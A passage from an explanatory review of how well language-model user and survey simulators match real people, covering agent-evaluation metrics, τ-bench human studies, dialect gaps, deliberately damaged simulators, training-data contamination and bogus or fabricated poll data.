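When predicting individual answers, the models had a mean absolute error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, almost as good as the 23 to 24 points for two simple regressions trained on human data. When predicting treatment effects, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4.

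The researchers then looked for a better prompt, using only the control group, as they would have to before a real experiment. Including example answers from similar people in the prompt gave the lowest MAE for all three models. But it made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effect on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points.

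For example, if simulated answers are 10 points too high in both the treatment and control groups, the errors cancel and the estimated treatment effect is exactly right. If a new prompt then corrects only the control group, the average error in the answers falls from 10 points to 5, but the error in the estimated effect rises from 0 to 10.

Li and Ji also found almost no relationship across countries between accurate answers and accurate effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the control group had only about 80 people per country. Each country's real effect is therefore uncertain by several points, which would hide some of any relationship, but this noise can't explain an increase from 8 to 44. All three models were small and are now outdated, so their error sizes may not carry over to current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

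A different prompt, which made the models reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions, gave the smallest effect errors overall, between 5 and 6 points. It also distorted the relations among answers the most. Environmental action and belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 among people, but in the GPT-4o-mini simulations they correlated at 0.39 with the original prompt and 0.75 with this one.

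## Simulated users in conversation, and tests of the measures themselves

A person and a simulation can be given the same survey question, but in a conversation each message depends on the one before it, so a real and a simulated conversation soon diverge even if they open with the same request. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginner who asked a software agent for help starting a YouTube channel on a topic that people search for but can't find. The real user turned down the first idea and then liked the agent's suggestion of alternate history. The user simulator opened with the same request but, after a different conversation, settled on strange internet behaviour. The researchers class this as a major change of goal. But the opening request named no topic, and the real user might also have chosen differently after a different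 conversation.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a real user's recorded messages are played back to a new agent, they don't react to that agent's advice. Researchers can also score one message at a time, as in the replays of shopping sessions, but different replies to the same question may all be reasonable, such as "yes", "go ahead" and "fine, but make it blue". Many studies therefore let the simulator hold the whole conversation, then compare its general behaviour with that of real users.

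### Scores for behaviour

A dialogue act is what a message does, such as reporting a fault, asking for a change or telling the agent to continue. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had a language model label every user message after the first with one dialogue act. They then compared the shares of each act:

overlap = Σ min(share of simulated messages, share of real messages)

Suppose 40% of people's messages ask for changes, 30% report faults and 30% tell the agent to continue, while the simulator's shares are 40%, 10% and 50%. The overlap is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The overlap always equals 1 minus the total variation distance and, like that distance, ignores which user did what. It also ignores timing, so a simulator that reports faults before the agent has made any could get a perfect score.

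For quantities such as message length, the same researchers use a ratio score:

ratio score = min(r, 1/r), where r = simulated value / real value

In their τ-bench study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient instead:

Dice = 2 × smaller value / sum of both values = 1 − difference / sum

If simulated users write 10 words per turn and real users write 20, the ratio score is 0.50 and the Dice score is 1 − 10/30 = 0.67. Dice is higher than the ratio whenever the two values differ and neither is zero, so a score of 0.67 in one paper can describe the same simulator as 0.50 in another.

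Both formulas measure relative differences, so a small change in how often a rare behaviour occurs can change the score a lot. In a test on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gave a Dice score of 0. With a different prompt, GPT-5-mini asked in 1.0% of messages, and the score rose to 0.89. The score can also depend on whether researchers count the messages that show a behaviour or the messages that don't. On the full set of tasks, 15.3% of people's messages contained polite wording, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a Dice score of 0.48. Counting the messages without polite wording gives 0.75 for the same conversations.

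### Errors, information and rankings

Real users tend to complain when something breaks. To measure this, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues flag agent messages that contain signs of an error, such as a failed command, and look at the user's next message:

Δ = share of negative replies after errors − share of negative replies otherwise

score = 1 − |Δ for simulated users − Δ for real users| / 2

If people reply negatively after 70% of errors and 40% of other messages, their Δ is 0.30. A simulator that replies negatively equally often after both has a Δ of 0, yet it scores 1 − 0.30/2 = 0.85. The formula divides by 2 because two values of Δ can differ by that much in theory, although realistic differences are far smaller. A score of 0.85 is therefore not evidence that a simulator responds differently to errors.

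Simulated and real users can also differ in how much of the information they supply. A simulated user may diagnose a bug that a real user would only describe as "not updating", which makes the agent's job easier. The researchers have a language model list the important pieces of information in each conversation, such as requirements, decisions and diagnoses, and attribute each to the user or the agent. They compare the odds that a piece came from the user in real and simulated conversations. If real users supply 60% of the information, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If simulated users supply 75%, the odds are 3. The odds differ by a factor of 2, which gives a ratio score of 0.50.

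A company that uses simulated users to choose between agents mainly needs the agents in the right order. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by looking at every pair of agents:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. If the simulated users put 30 of them in the same order as real users do, τ is (30 − 6)/36 = 0.67. An agent's rank in this study depends on a satisfaction score, which rises when users accept the agent's work or end the session and falls when they correct or reject the work. Counting the end of a session in the agent's favour is questionable, since people also leave when they give up.

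### Clustering conversations

The measures above require researchers to decide in advance which behaviours to count. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, instead derived the categories from the data. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, gave 24 simulators a summary of each real user's goal, and had the simulators talk to a fixed assistant.

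A language model described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation under six headings, including how users made requests, how they responded and how much background they gave. A second model converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the conversations into 500 groups. If 3% of real conversations but only 0.2% of simulated ones fall into a group of terse, impatient users, the simulator is missing most of those users. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and simulated group shares for some of the simulators.

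| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With 500 groups and 5,000 conversations on each side, chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 0.03. Real users therefore match other real users about as closely as this method can measure. The best simulator is about nine times as far from real users as other real users are in coding, and about twenty times as far in writing. UserLM-8b has the best result for writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations.

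Part of the gap could come from the different assistants. The simulators all talked to a Qwen3.5 model, while the people in WildChat had talked to older chatbots that probably made different mistakes. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't include this difference.

The simulators' rankings hardly changed with the number of groups or the clustering algorithm. Fifteen people checked the groups by picking the odd one out from three descriptions, two of which came from the same group. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This confirms that the groups are meaningful, but not that the descriptions fit the conversations, which these people did not see. The results depend heavily on the descriptions, because clustering the raw text instead gave low divergences for every simulator. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to shared vocabulary, since two users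 who want the same Python script will use many of the same words.

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too few conversations with terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and too many with friendly users who exchanged greetings and offered enthusiastic thanks. Simulators also resemble one another. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much less than the divergence between any simulator and real users. Several simulators may therefore give similar results for an agent only because they share the same faults.

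### Classifiers that detect simulated users

Researchers can also train a classifier, a program that learns to tell real conversations from simulated ones. If it does no better than a coin flip on new conversations, it has found no usable difference. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numerical descriptions for each simulator, and it was right 90.9% to 99.6% of the time. With equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, the best possible accuracy is

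accuracy = ½ + total variation distance / 2

An accuracy of 90.9% therefore implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82. Even for the hardest simulator to detect, the descriptions of real and simulated users overlap very little.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, trained a classifier on real conversations and on simulated ones from several simulators. Their "human-likeness score" is the classifier's estimated probability that a conversation is real. Off-the-shelf language models often do poorly at telling real conversations from simulated ones, so fooling one is weak evidence that a simulator is realistic. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in Google's summary of the project, report that the trained classifier recognised nearly all simulated conversations, and they mention flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking as giveaways.

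High detectability is hard to interpret by itself because the classifier may rely on a harmless difference. A simulated shopper's perfect grammar probably has little effect on whether an agent finds the right shoes, but endless patience could have a large effect, because the agent can then succeed after mistakes that would have driven a real customer away.

### From a good agent to a bad one

Developers often use simulated users to test agents that no real user has tried, so the simulator has to react properly to behaviour absent from its training data. For ConvApparel, Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with one of two agents. The good agent was helpful and had a working search. The bad agent subtly misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched with incomplete product information. The researchers randomly assigned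 about 80% of the tasks to the good agent, and participants did not know that there were two. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn.

With the bad agent, average satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23 and frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. A counterfactual test checks whether a simulator that knows only the good agent changes in the same way:

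change = behaviour with the bad agent − behaviour with the good agent

As with treatment effects, a simulator can get the change right and the level wrong.

The researchers tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models, each in 300 conversations with either agent. One had only a written prompt, another also received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on real conversations. For this test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good agent. Meshi and Goldman report that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad agent, even though its prompt told it to quit if it felt overly annoyed. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, so they seem to have learned something about how people react, not just how people talk to a good shopping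 assistant.

The size of this change is less certain than its direction. A language model rated the simulated users' feelings, while the participants had rated their own. When a language model rated the real conversations, it exaggerated the difference between the two agents. A fair comparison would use the same rater for real and simulated conversations. The test also covers only one kind of bad agent, so a simulator that passes might still react unrealistically to one that is rude or very slow.

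### 451 people on τ-bench

In the study of 165 τ-bench tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people playing the customer. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Testing this agent only on simulated customers could therefore have overestimated its success rate by up to 14 percentage points.

The conversations suggest some reasons. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person needed eight. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, although they did not vary one behaviour at a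 time to see which ones raised the success rate.

To summarise the match, the researchers average six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four come from Dice coefficients for communication style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth compares simulated and human ratings of the agent. The last is based on calibration error, which compares success rates among tasks of similar difficulty:

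calibration error = Σ share of tasks at each level × |success with simulators − success with people|

If a simulator's success rate is 20 percentage points too low on hard tasks and 20 points too high on an equal number of easy tasks, its overall success rate is correct, but its calibration error is 0.20.

The human row in the table compares separate groups of participants on the same tasks.

| | Communication style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Calibration error | Index |
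|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the least humanlike in conversation, yet it reproduced the agent's success rates as well as another group of people did. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed might reasonably prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite its lower index. More capable models were not generally more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, both well below the much older GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

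HumanLM-opinion came last here, but in the clustering study it was among the closest to real users in coding. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and preferences, which small specialised models often fail to do, while a WildChat user only has a general goal. Realism in one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence of realism in another.

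The "reaction to errors" score requires some caution because it counts emotional words, accusations and changes of plan in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. For example, a customer who says "actually, send the blue one instead" may have changed their mind without reacting to any mistake.

The researchers also tried to fix the simulator by adding their findings to its prompt. On 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite wording fell from 44% to 28% of messages, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and expressions of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Other prompts may work better, but correcting one behaviour can make others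 less realistic.

Simulated users' ratings of the agent also matched people's poorly. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more humanlike than people did, by 55% of the scale's range. Its ratings were also higher for the interaction overall, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one, also often disagreed with users. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

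The human results come from American participants, most of them native English speakers, who dealt with a single agent. A repeat of the test with a different agent and five simulators produced a similar ranking but included no new human data.

### Dialect, age and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulated customers represent some real users better than others. They used τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. When they changed only the model simulating the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point difference is as large as many differences between competing agents, so a leaderboard has to use the same simulator for every agent.

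To choose tasks for the human comparison, they ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked 18, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then completed four tasks each. The American sample consisted of White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people. The table shows the American results, with calibration error in percentage points.

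| Age | Agent's success rate, Standard American English | Agent's success rate, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The agent succeeded 11 percentage points less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Because the two groups differ in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference. Participants outside the United States were all aged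 18 to 34. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, with calibration errors of 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points. The differences between countries were not significant.

A single simulated customer cannot represent both groups, because it gives one success rate for each task. With about 27 conversations per difficulty level, chance alone could also produce a calibration error of 5 to 7 points in a typical age group. The overall gap between the two dialects is harder to explain by chance, because those samples are larger.

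The overall calibration error for Americans was 15.1 points. Simulated customers never succeeded on the hardest tasks, while real people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, real people succeeded 39.0% of the time. The gap on the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers chose them. If simulated customers succeed on a task 20% of the time in the long run, they still have a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). They therefore probably failed some of the hardest tasks by chance, and would have succeeded on a few of them in new runs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging difficulty over all their simulators.

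Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62% of the real ones and 40% of the simulated ones. They blamed the agent alone for 24% of the real failures and 49% of the simulated ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on misunderstandings. Some of the human mistakes may come from the role-play, though, because a participant can overlook a product in the instructions that a real customer returning it would be unlikely to forget.

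### Damaging simulators on purpose

The measures need testing too, and one way is to compare them with human opinion. Zheng and colleagues found that their measure of interaction quality agreed with participants' preferences 78.5% of the time. Good overall agreement doesn't show which faults a measure overlooks, so Zhou, Hsu and colleagues damaged a simulator in ten known ways and checked whether its scores fell.

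The test started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games, images and similar projects. A language model wrote a profile of each user, with their goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. A simulator built on GPT-5.6 Terra then used this profile in two new conversations with the same agent, one normal and one with a deliberate fault. A set of measures counted as detecting the fault if at least one of them reliably gave the faulty conversations a lower score.

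The table shows which of four earlier sets of measures detected each fault. The fourth, the τ-bench index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none.

| Fault | What the simulated user does | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work | None |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical even when the work is good | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
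| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts | SimulatorArena |
| Stopping early | Leaves after half as many turns as the real user | SWE-Together |
| Front-loading | States all requirements in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Wrong goal | Steers towards a different product | VISTA |
| Forgotten requirements | Loses the list of firm requirements | SWE-Together |
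| Changed style | Writes in a contrasting tone | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Acting as a programmer | Diagnoses bugs and proposes fixes | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Changed language | Switches language after the first message | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, VISTA caught five, and the researchers' own suite caught all ten. That suite combines ranking agreement, the comparisons of group behaviour described above, and checks on whether each simulated user keeps the real user's goal, requirements and personality.

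The score of ten out of ten is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the faults themselves, sorted them by the same three levels as their suite, and say that gaps they found in earlier measures motivated the suite's design. The suite would also have to catch faults chosen by someone else before it could be called better in general. The earlier measures also do better together than separately, missing only favouritism when combined.

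The zero for the τ-bench index partly reflects a weaker test. The index only works on groups of conversations, so the researchers compared samples of 100 at a time, while they could test most other measures on every pair of conversations. When they changed the user's style, the index gave the normal group a higher score in 91% of samples, which did not count as a detection because the rule required at least 97.5%. The rule also favours suites with many measures. If a suite has eight independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%.

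### Why stopping early can raise a score

When simulated users stopped early, the score for the mix of dialogue acts rose by 18 points on a 100-point scale, and the average score for group behaviour rose by almost 8. The normal simulator was already unrealistic because it continued conversations much longer than people do. If real users send 10 messages and the simulator sends 25, for example, the ratio score for length is 10/25 = 0.40. If the simulator stops after 5 messages, the score rises to 5/10 = 0.50, even though the simulated user may leave before checking the work.

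Length was not the main cause. Stopping early also removed about six corrections per conversation, which probably brought the mix of dialogue acts closer to that of real users, so one fault partly cancelled another. Researchers who tune a simulator to maximise such a score could easily make the simulator worse in this way. Two other checks in the same suite detected the early stops, because users who leave early more often drop requirements or abandon their goal.

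VISTA, which scores how consistently a simulated user follows its profile, had a similar problem with simulated users that approved broken work. It scored the damaged group higher in nearly every sample, possibly because a user that accepts everything has few opportunities to contradict its profile.

### Detecting a fault and filtering it out

In these tests, each damaged conversation had a normal counterpart with the same starting point. Someone removing bad simulations from a large collection has no such counterparts, and the task is much harder. When favouritism affected a tenth of the favoured agent's conversations, ranking agreement gave the group without favouritism a higher score only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. This figure rose to 99% when favouritism affected all of the agent's conversations.

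The suite's personality measure worked best on individual conversations. At a threshold that only 5% of damaged conversations passed, 68% of conversations with real users passed, but only 10% of those with the undamaged simulator did. Much of the measure's apparent success may therefore come from distinguishing real users from simulated ones rather than from detecting damage.

Human raters also struggled to tell damaged conversations from normal ones. Shown one of each side by side, they scored 56% at identifying the damaged one, counting "unsure" as half correct. They did no better than chance at spotting front-loading, and scored only 68% for a change of language. A quick read by a person is not a reliable substitute for these measures.

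### Realistic users and useful rankings

The researchers used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 sessions. The real satisfaction ranking for the nine agents came from about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
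| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The ranking column averages Kendall's τ with a score for the gaps between agents. SimulatorArena's method had the highest τ, 0.67, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Claude Sonnet 5 had a τ of 0.44, with 26 pairs in the right order. This difference of four pairs is small. The same language model also labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its mistakes could affect both rankings in the same way. The last column favours the three simulators with full profiles, because the profiles came from the complete real sessions and include requirements that the user only mentioned later.

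Across the six simulators, the scores for group behaviour and for ranking have a correlation of −0.06, though six are too few for a firm conclusion. MIMESIS-9B matched real users' general behaviour better than two of the profile-based simulators did, but it was the worst of the six at ranking the agents.

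## When the reference data mislead

The measures described so far assume that the human data are accurate and that the model has not seen them. If either assumption fails, the measures can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. A model that has seen a survey's published results will look better at simulating people than it is, and a model that describes the public accurately will score badly if the human sample is poor.

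### Results the model has already read

Language models learn from text that includes news reports about polls and journal articles about experiments. When this text contains test material, researchers call it contamination. Verasight points out that most tests of simulated opinion use outcomes that may have appeared in the model's training data, so they can't distinguish skill from memory.

Contamination can also involve a study's questions rather than its results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) looked for signs that models had memorised four psychological questionnaires. The signs were stronger for the Big Five Inventory (about 12,600 citations) and the Portrait Values Questionnaire (about 7,100) than for the other two (about 4,200 and 3,400). Fame is a plausible cause, though four questionnaires are too few to establish it. A model that has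 memorised a personality test may also have learned which items measure the same trait, and could answer them more consistently than a person would.

The most direct check for contamination is to ask the model to recite the published results. Doudkin tried this in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), and the models declined. As Doudkin acknowledges, this doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can decline to recite a table and still base its estimates on memorized figures.

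A better check uses results collected after the model's training ended. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compared 16 models on 961 older questions from seven survey programmes and on 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after all 16 had finished training. The table gives accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would produce an equally good estimate. The last column converts this number into the typical error for an answer that about half of people choose.

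| Model and questions | Worth in people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, General Social Survey (21 questions) | 345 | 2.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, each of the other six programmes | 13 to 79 | 5.6 to 13.9 points |
| Best model, 250 new poll questions | 49 | 7.1 points |

Memorisation is the most likely reason for the General Social Survey result, because the survey is old, public and widely cited. The American sample can't fully explain the result, since OpinionQA, another of the seven programmes, also covers Americans. The exact figure of 345 is very uncertain, though, because it is based on only 21 questions.

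The overall averages don't show this result because the old and new questions cover different countries. The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better, while the older surveys also cover Africa and Latin America. The best model was therefore worth 49 people on the new questions and 23 on all the older ones together, even though contamination would favor the older ones. A comparison of old and new questions needs similar countries and topics in both sets. The models' ranking was nearly the same on both sets (rank correlation 0.98), so memory doesn't seem to have had much influence on which models did best.

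Park and colleagues also tested their simulations on the General Social Survey, but they predicted individual answers. A model that has memorized that 60% of Americans give a certain answer can predict that answer for everyone, but the percentage doesn't help it identify the participants who answered differently. The baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone already has this advantage, so memorizing published totals can do little to inflate a simulation's gain over it.

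### Unpublished results and altered experiments

Researchers can also test a model on unpublished human results. Hewitt and colleagues did this with unpublished experiments and found a correlation of 0.90. Doudkin calculated unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, on a question about life events such as marriage or a visit to an emergency room. Using the published national figures as the estimate for each group gave an average error of 7.0 percentage points. Neither simulating respondents nor asking the model directly for the group's percentages did better.

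Asking models directly for published national results gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for simulated respondents. Matching a published total is therefore no evidence that a model can simulate individuals, because it can do so without simulating anyone. The poor results for the three groups could mean that the models had reproduced memorized national figures, or only that they couldn't predict how the groups differed.

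Recht mentions a test by Eva Vivalt in which language models were surprisingly accurate at predicting the results of randomised trials published in 2026. But the publication date is a less secure cutoff than the fieldwork date, because researchers often share their results well before publication.

To check whether a model is reproducing a famous experiment from its training data, researchers can change details such as the names, the amounts of money and the story, while keeping the structure. In a study by Peng and colleagues, for instance, digital twins showed the default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Real participants need to take the altered version too, because a new story may also change how they respond. If the effect is weaker in them, a weaker effect in the simulation is correct and is not evidence that the model had memorised the original.

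### Are distributions harder to memorise?

In SimBench, models predict how answers are distributed across a whole group, which Hu and colleagues argue largely avoids contamination. Even a model trained on thousands of individual records would still have to work out what share of, say, women in Slovakia gave each answer. Most of the data are in archives, in statistical software formats that web scrapers can't easily read. The best models also score only about 60 out of 100 on the American opinion questions that are most likely to appear in training data, and scores rise steadily with model size. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out contamination without access to the training data.

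The argument against memorisation is convincing for narrow groups, whose results seldom appear in print. It is weaker for the part of the benchmark that covers whole populations, because survey organisations publish the same percentages the benchmark uses. A score of 60 doesn't rule out memorisation either, since a model that remembered 40% of the distributions perfectly and scored 33 on the rest would average about 60. Larger models also tend to memorise more text, so a steady rise in scores with model size could come from either memorisation or better simulation.

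The results for Claude Fable 5.2 partly support both sides. The model had apparently memorised distributions from the General Social Survey, so asking for distributions doesn't by itself prevent a model from relying on memory. But SimBench excludes that survey for licensing reasons, and the model was much less accurate on the other six programmes, which SimBench includes.

### Answers in the prompt

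A model can also find the answer in the information that researchers give it. Digital twins are especially vulnerable because their profiles contain so many of a person's answers. In the ten-person example, suppose each profile includes the person's first answer and the researchers score the twins against the retest. A program that simulates nothing and just copies the first answer is right for seven of the ten people, so its normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.70 = 1.

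To prevent this, researchers remove the tested question from the profile, along with any other entries that give the answer away, such as a year of birth when the question is about age. They may also remove the rest of the question's battery, a set of questions with a shared format, such as ratings of several politicians. Under the strictest rule, they remove everything on the same subject, as Park and colleagues did in one early test. If the profile is a summary, the researchers have to write it after these deletions, because a summary of the full questionnaire may repeat a deleted answer in other words.

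*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* shows how much related questions in the prompt can improve a model's estimates. The researchers gave 13 models the results for half the questions in weekly American polls and asked them to estimate the other half. For 61 of the 246 questions, the prompt included another question from the same battery, and the strongest models' worth in people rose more than fivefold. For the other 185, four strong models gained 28% to 41%, and the remaining nine gained 2% to 19%. These results were for whole populations, but related answers in a twin's profile can have the same effect. Researchers should report the two kinds of question separately, because an overall average depends on how many of the tested questions have a closely related question in the prompt.

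Other answers from a survey may also help a model predict the sample instead of the public. On 206 of these questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 people without help, 31 with recent results from other pollsters, 33 with results from the previous week's report, and 54 with other results from the same survey. The batteries probably account for part of the increase to 54. But if a week's sample included too many Democrats, its other answers would reflect that, and the model would score higher for reproducing the sampling error.

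Copying the closest available answer is a useful baseline. For 44 questions that the pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was worth 286 people. With that result in its prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 390, but it changed the earlier figures by less than one percentage point on average. Someone who saw only the 390 could easily mistake these small adjustments for a very good simulation.

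A prompt can legitimately include information that strongly predicts the answer. Verasight reports that Argyle and colleagues' simulated voters matched real people's votes about 90% of the time. The voter descriptions included party and ideology, which are good predictors of how Americans vote. Comparing that match rate with the accuracy of a prediction from party alone would show how much the language model added.

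### Bogus respondents

SimBench and many other comparisons rely partly on opt-in samples, whose members sign themselves up and usually collect a small reward for each survey. Some are bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study, examined a sample of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. It included four trap questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes:

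- 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.
- 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which ceased to exist in 1920.
- 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker.
- 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up.

Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one question. A simulation in which nobody had been to space would be 10 percentage points off on the first question, even though it would be right about Americans.

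Ordinary questions have the same problem, but it is harder to notice in them. When Pew asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally, 43% chose "no" if that answer came first and 34% if it came second. A simulation's apparent error could therefore change by 9 points depending on the order of the answers. Removing people who had failed a trap question roughly halved this difference.

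Bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic. Among people who described themselves as Hispanic, answer order made a 17-point difference. If a simulation matches such a group poorly, the problem may be in the human data.

Screening can also remove the wrong people. Before screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. The trap questions reduced this share to 1%, but keeping only people whom Pew could find in voter records raised it to 12%. Nearly half the sample had declined to give contact details, and these people were much less likely to be bogus respondents than those who agreed.

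Bad answers can even make a total more accurate. In the unscreened sample, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% of the 2024 presidential vote, close to the real result, which Trump won by about 2 points. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, depending on the method. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, while the bogus ones tended to say they had voted for Trump, possibly because they were naming the winner. A simulation could therefore match the unscreened total without resembling either the genuine or the bogus respondents.

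A study that demands more of participants should have fewer bogus respondents. The two-hour interview and second round in the study by Park and colleagues probably deterred most of them. But people who complete such a study may also be more conscientious than average and answer more consistently.

### Chatbots, invented polls and the wrong population

Some respondents have a chatbot answer for them. Mercer classed only 1% of written answers as probably AI-generated, but that figure includes only answers with an obvious AI style, and the survey is now two years old. Chatbot answers can make a simulation look more accurate than it is, because it is partly scored against another language model. Suppose a simulation matches 60% of people's answers and 90% of chatbots' answers. If chatbots supply a tenth of the answers, its measured accuracy is 63%.

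Occasionally a reference poll has no respondents at all. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* that the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had no real data behind most of its polls. By then, several aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had picked up its figures. AAPOR (2026), the professional association of American survey researchers, had already condemned another organisation for inventing polls in August. Wedgewood's figures also appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 election races, so a simulator with web access could take in invented data too.

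Even honest answers can mislead if they come from a different population than the one being simulated. Doudkin left one comparison out of the main results because the human figures covered British internet users, while the simulation covered all British adults. If 90% of adults use the internet and 80% of those users bank online, then 72% of all adults bank online. A perfect simulation of all adults would therefore appear to be 8 points too low.

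### Measuring and forecasting

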